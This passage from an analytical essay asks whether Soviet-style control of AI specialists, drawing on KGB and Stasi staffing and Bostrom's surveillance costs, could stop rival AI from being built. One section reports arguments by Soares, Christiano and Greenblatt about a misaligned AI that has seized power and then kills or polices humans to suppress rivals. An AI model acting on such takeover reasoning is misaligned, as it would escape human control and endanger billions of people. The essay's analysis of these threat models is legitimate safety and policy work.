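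The September rules do give engineers an incentive to leave early, though. Asia Times (2026) describes the rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking what they know. A graduate with little experience can still leave, but he may need permission once he has led an important project.

A ban on experienced specialists leaving could defeat its purpose if it leads more new graduates to go abroad. In an invented example, 30 of 100 talented graduates go abroad at once, 20 leave later and 50 stay. A perfect ban would keep the 20 who leave later. But if it led x more graduates to leave at once, 70 − x would stay, so the country would keep more talent only if x were below 20. The country might still accept a larger loss of new graduates, since they know fewer secrets than people who have run a project.

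The controls could also discourage Chinese researchers who are already abroad from coming home. About a quarter of the DeepSeek authors in the Hoover study had studied or worked in the United States. A researcher there today who returns to an important job in China may need permission to leave again.

China already had trouble attracting AI researchers from abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. That ratio predates the travel limits, so they cannot have caused it. The gap may narrow because the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants.

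Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, expects limits on skilled workers to harm China more than limits on moving money. Her example is a process engineer who turns down a job abroad because he fears an indefinite ban. Her argument is a forecast about foreign business and investment. A Chinese official might consider the engineer's decision a success, since he stayed and kept working in China.

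## Would controlling specialists stop rival AI, and be cheaper than controlling everyone?

China's travel limits keep AI specialists at home, where they go on building AI. A controller who wanted no rival AI would need them to stop. At the staffing levels of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, watching the world's AI researchers would take about 1,900 officers and informers, and watching everyone on Earth would take about 32 million. Even if these estimates are badly wrong, watching only the researchers would take far fewer people. But 1,900 would be enough only if someone had already closed the borders and taken over the economy, as the Soviet state had, and if methods meant to get work out of experts were also good at preventing it.

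### Would a misaligned AI act against rivals?

The most extreme controller would be a misaligned AI that had already taken power. No AI system has done this, so the case rests on argument alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares gives a reason to expect such an AI to act against rivals. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI. He argues that people who had just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might endanger the first even if humans themselves did not.

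Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt, since they would be trying to evade the monitoring. He therefore does not expect the AI to respond by controlling experts.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the same page. He thought a very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources and still face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter added that several AI police officers for every human would take few extra resources, because they would be copies of machines the AI already used everywhere. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, partly because a weaker AI might have no other way to be sure that humans were harmless.

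In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt also treats the AI's strength as important. An AI without total dominance might kill most people to hold on to power, or spare them because it temporarily needed human allies. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction, but he calls the notes "low-effort" and speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back, so he thinks either fairly few would die or everyone would.

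Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on a 2025 book, think humans would have no chance in such a fight. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, quotes their comparison with "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. An AI that strong would not need Soviet methods of controlling specialists to stop its rivals.

An AI would have a use for controls on specialists only if it could police experts in many countries but could not yet watch or kill everyone. It would probably still need people to run its chip plants and power stations. Beria similarly depended on physicists he distrusted but could not replace. A government that wanted to stop rival AI would face the same problem.

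The rivals might also be other AI systems. If several companies and governments had their own powerful systems, those systems could do much of the research on a successor, and monitoring human experts would not reveal it. AI agents already complete some of OpenAI's research tasks without help.

### Counting the watchers

The Lithuanian KGB's industrial department had roughly one officer for every 540 people with top-secret clearance and one informer for every 59. At those ratios, monitoring 100,000 AI researchers would take about 185 officers and 1,700 informers. Monitoring two million people, about as many as the chip industry employs directly, would take 3,700 officers and 33,900 informers.

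Harrison and Zaksauskienė compare the number of security staff and informers per thousand residents in several communist countries. The table applies these rates to the world's population.

| People watched | Model | Watchers per thousand | Watchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI researchers | Lithuanian industrial department | 19 | 1,900 |
| 2 million specialists | Lithuanian industrial department | 19 | 37,600 |
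| 8 billion people | Poland, 1970 | 1 | 8 million |
| 8 billion people | Soviet Lithuania, 1970 | 4 | 32 million |
| 8 billion people | East Germany, at the end | 17 | 136 million |

The East German figure may be too high. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts the Stasi, East Germany's security police, at 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers in the 1980s. That is about 13 per thousand people, which would mean 107 million worldwide. Poland's surveillance density nearly tripled by 1985, and nobody has explained why the countries differed so much. But even the lowest estimate for watching the whole world is more than 200 times the number of people needed to watch two million specialists.

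The saving comes entirely from watching fewer people. Each specialist would get more attention than an ordinary citizen of East Germany did.

### What would it cost to monitor everyone?

Watching eight billion people with human informers would be expensive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a technical alternative while exploring what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing it. Catherine Brewer, who has misgivings about worldwide surveillance, notes in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) that Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

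In Bostrom's example, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. Bostrom was working out how cheap the system would have to become, so the $140 is not an estimate of what it would cost today.

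At the same price, monitoring 100,000 AI researchers would cost $14 million a year, and monitoring two million specialists would cost $280 million. Meta reportedly offered some individual AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. So cost would hardly limit a government that wanted to watch only AI researchers, even if the real price were ten times higher.

Bostrom deliberately said little about the drawbacks of monitoring everyone, though he mentioned that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. His figure excludes such harms.

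### The damage in East Germany

The best evidence on such harm comes from research on the Stasi's informers. Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different, such as towns with important factories or more opposition. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's districts had almost no political power of their own, so these counties lived under the same laws. But each district's Stasi office decided for itself how heavily to spy, so the counties could have very different numbers of informers.

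The economists compared pairs of neighbours like this. To further reduce the influence of local conditions, they predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They followed people first surveyed in 1990 and classified them by where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

Active informers made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county. An increase of 0.14 percentage points, one standard deviation, lowered a person's later income by about €84 a month. It also raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points and lowered the chance of becoming self-employed by 1.6 points. People from heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. The political effects appeared right after reunification, the income effects only in the mid-1990s.

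Lichter and colleagues think the loss of trust came first and made people invest less in education. The Stasi also kept some suspected critics out of university, which could have lowered their incomes whether or not they trusted anyone.

Across all counties, people in heavily watched ones trusted strangers slightly more. The loss of trust appeared only when the economists compared neighbouring counties, so the result depends on those neighbours being alike in other ways. They had similar industries and similar histories of protest, which is reassuring. The version published in an economics journal, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also finds a lasting loss of trust.

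An early draft, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also reported fewer patents per person, which would matter a lot to a government that wanted its own scientists to stay inventive. That finding came from a different method, and patents are not among the main results of the 2019 version.

The study does not measure the total damage, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how large it might be. The average county was about 2.7 standard deviations above having no informers. If each standard deviation lowered income by 0.056 on a logarithmic scale, the total loss was

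1 − e^(−0.056 × 2.7) ≈ 14%.

That would be at least fourteen times the cost of Bostrom's devices. The estimate is uncertain, because no county was free of informers and the first few may have done more or less harm than later ones. A camera might also damage trust less than a friend who turns out to be an informer. Still, the harm could easily cost more than the equipment, though it would be much smaller if the controller watched only specialists. The loss would matter to a misaligned AI only if it depended on the human economy.

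### Could anyone control only the experts?

The KGB's industrial department in Lithuania had 265 officers and informers, about 2 percent of the 12,000 people who worked or informed for the KGB there. The department relied on the rest. Other officers monitored telephone calls, kept the files, and ran offices in every town and rural district. Clearance checks depended on records the KGB had been collecting all over the country for years. A controller who had to build all this first would need something closer to the 32 million people in the table than to the 1,900.

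Harrison and Zaksauskienė describe a standard Soviet method for taking control of a territory. Officials registered the population, recruited informers, locked up public and private records, removed the old elite, and gave the state a monopoly of housing and business. Internal passports, introduced in December 1932, tied city residents to a registered address. These controls applied to ordinary workers as much as to physicists.

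East Germany suggests how much a closed border added. The Stasi was founded in 1950, but about 2.7 million people left the country between 1949 and 1961, or roughly 225,000 a year. After the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, emigration fell to an average of about 17,000 people a year, or 0.1 percent of the population, and most of them left legally. The Stasi was also growing, so the Wall does not explain the whole decline. But emigration dropped at once, long before the Stasi reached its full size.

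Most governments already issue passports and keep tax records, and phone companies know roughly where their customers are, so a modern controller would not have to pay for much of the groundwork that the Soviets laid. It would still lack control over jobs, because an AI researcher who loses a job can apply to another company or start a new one.

### What about other countries?

The Soviet Union had complete control over its own specialists but could not use it to stop other countries from building the bomb. It came closest to trying with China. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not deliver a promised sample bomb, and in 1960 it called its experts home. Losing the experts probably delayed the Chinese, but they carried on with their own scientists and tested a bomb in October 1964.

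If about 30,000 of the world's 100,000 AI researchers work in China, the Chinese government could stop all of them and 70,000 would still be working elsewhere. An agreement between China and the United States would cover many more, since the leading companies are mostly in those two countries. But each government would have to trust the other to restrain its specialists, and would have a strong reason to keep a few of its own working in secret in case the other cheated.

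A misaligned AI with influence in many countries might not need an agreement. But it would still need people or machines to enforce its rules in each country, and a government that discovered what was happening might start building its own AI for protection.

### Getting work out of experts, and preventing it

People trying to prevent a technology have no clear test of success, as weapons builders do when they test a bomb. If the technology doesn't appear, the controls may have worked, nobody may have tried to build it, or a secret project may not be finished yet. The KGB had the same trouble interpreting a decade in which it found no spies.

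Iraq shows that inspections can miss a real weapons programme and that governments can believe in one that does not exist. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found a large secret uranium enrichment programme that routine inspections had missed. By 2002 the American government believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In the months before the 2003 invasion, inspectors visited sites and interviewed scientists and found no sign of this, but they could not convince Washington. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

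Prevention also leaves less room for failure. The Soviet bomb project could carry a few idle or disloyal scientists, but a single rival AI might be enough to defeat someone trying to prevent one. Suppose each of 100,000 specialists has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a secret project that the controller misses. The chance of at least one such project over ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(100,000 × 10) ≈ 63%.

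The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most secret projects would fail. But a controller who catches almost everyone on a long list can still expect to miss someone.

A controller who bans the work would also have weaker incentives to offer than the Soviet state, which could use the work itself to reward its physicists. The controller could pay specialists to do something else, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying 100,000 AI researchers $300,000 a year each would cost $30 billion a year, a small fraction of Bostrom's $1.12 trillion. But the payments would give other people a reason to become AI researchers, and the Western grants did help some weapons institutes recruit young scientists.

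These newcomers are the hardest part of the problem. If only 1 percent of the world's 47 million software developers learned to do AI research, they would add 470,000 names to the list, nearly five times as many as it had originally. The novice bomb designers at Livermore learned quickly from public sources, without the AI tutors that newcomers could use today. A controller could try to slow newcomers by restricting university courses and removing published papers, but that would mean controlling what millions of students may read.

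### Chips and power are easier to watch

A newcomer with a good idea still needs computers to run it on. Developers train large AI systems in data centres full of specialised chips, and these buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, used about 300 megawatts, as much electricity as 250,000 households.

Watching chip plants, chip sales and large data centres is the best answer to most of the objections so far, because a controller would not have to know every researcher's name or prove that nobody anywhere was thinking about AI. The Soviet Union could not hide its uranium plants from American spy planes, and chip plants and large data centres would also be hard to hide.

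But the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Another Epoch study, from 2024, found that better methods had halved it for language models about every eight months. If that continued, a system that needs a 300-megawatt data centre today would need about five megawatts in four years, after six halvings. Many ordinary data centres use more than that. The estimate is uncertain, and methods may not improve as fast for later models, but it would gradually become easier to build a capable system within any fixed limit on computing.

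Researchers discover those better methods, so restricting researchers could keep limits on computing useful for longer. This is a more modest and more plausible reason to control specialists than the hope that controlling them alone would stop rival AI. AI systems that do research would weaken this argument, because they could keep finding better methods while the human experts were under watch.

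Restricting developers now would not remove the copies of AI models that already exist. Companies have published the weights of many capable models, and people all over the world have downloaded them.

### What if AI does the watching?

The KGB needed informers because its officers could not listen to everyone themselves. AI can now do much of that work. American and Mexican students whom psychologists recorded in the 2000s spoke about 16,000 words a day. Over a year, that is nearly eight million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens of text for its cheapest Gemini 2.5 model, so reading a transcript of everything a person said in a year would cost about 80 cents. Doing this for everyone in the world would cost a little over $6 billion a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but the cost of reading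 it is no longer a good reason to restrict surveillance to a short list of people.

Governments and police forces are already using AI this way or trying to. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Nobody has shown that the system was built. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

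London's police have published better performance figures. Their system scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, compared them with lists of wanted people, and raised only ten false alarms. It contributed to 962 arrests. But matching a face to a list is much easier than working out whether a stranger is secretly building an AI. The police also can't know how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

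Monitoring only specialists would still produce fewer false alarms than monitoring everyone. If software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would raise 100 false alarms among 100,000 specialists, which a small team could check. Among eight billion people, it would raise eight million.

Someone also has to act on the real alarms. Between 1967 and 1971 the Lithuanian KGB received about 2,500 useful warnings a year, had nearly 1,200 cases under investigation, and prosecuted 35 people. The same rates would mean about three million investigations a year for a population of eight billion. AI could do much of the paperwork, but people would still have to search buildings and make arrests. The commenter who thought AI police would be cheap assumed the AI would already have capable robots everywhere, which no AI has now.

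An AI can't read what it has no access to. The Samsung researcher accused of copying chip recipes by hand left nothing to find on the company's computers. The KGB needed microphones and informers to learn what Landau said in his flat. If two engineers leave their phones at home and go for a walk, software can't hear them unless there is a microphone nearby. To learn about such conversations, a controller would still need engineers willing to inform on their colleagues.

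Dealing with open refusal would take even more people. If one in a hundred of the 100,000 AI researchers defied the controller as Sakharov did, there would be 1,000 homes to guard. Guarding them day and night, as the police guarded Sakharov's in Gorky, would take at least 4,000 officers. That is more than twice as many people as the KGB's ratios allow for watching all 100,000 researchers. Prison would need fewer guards per person, which may be why Russia now sends its physicists to prison.
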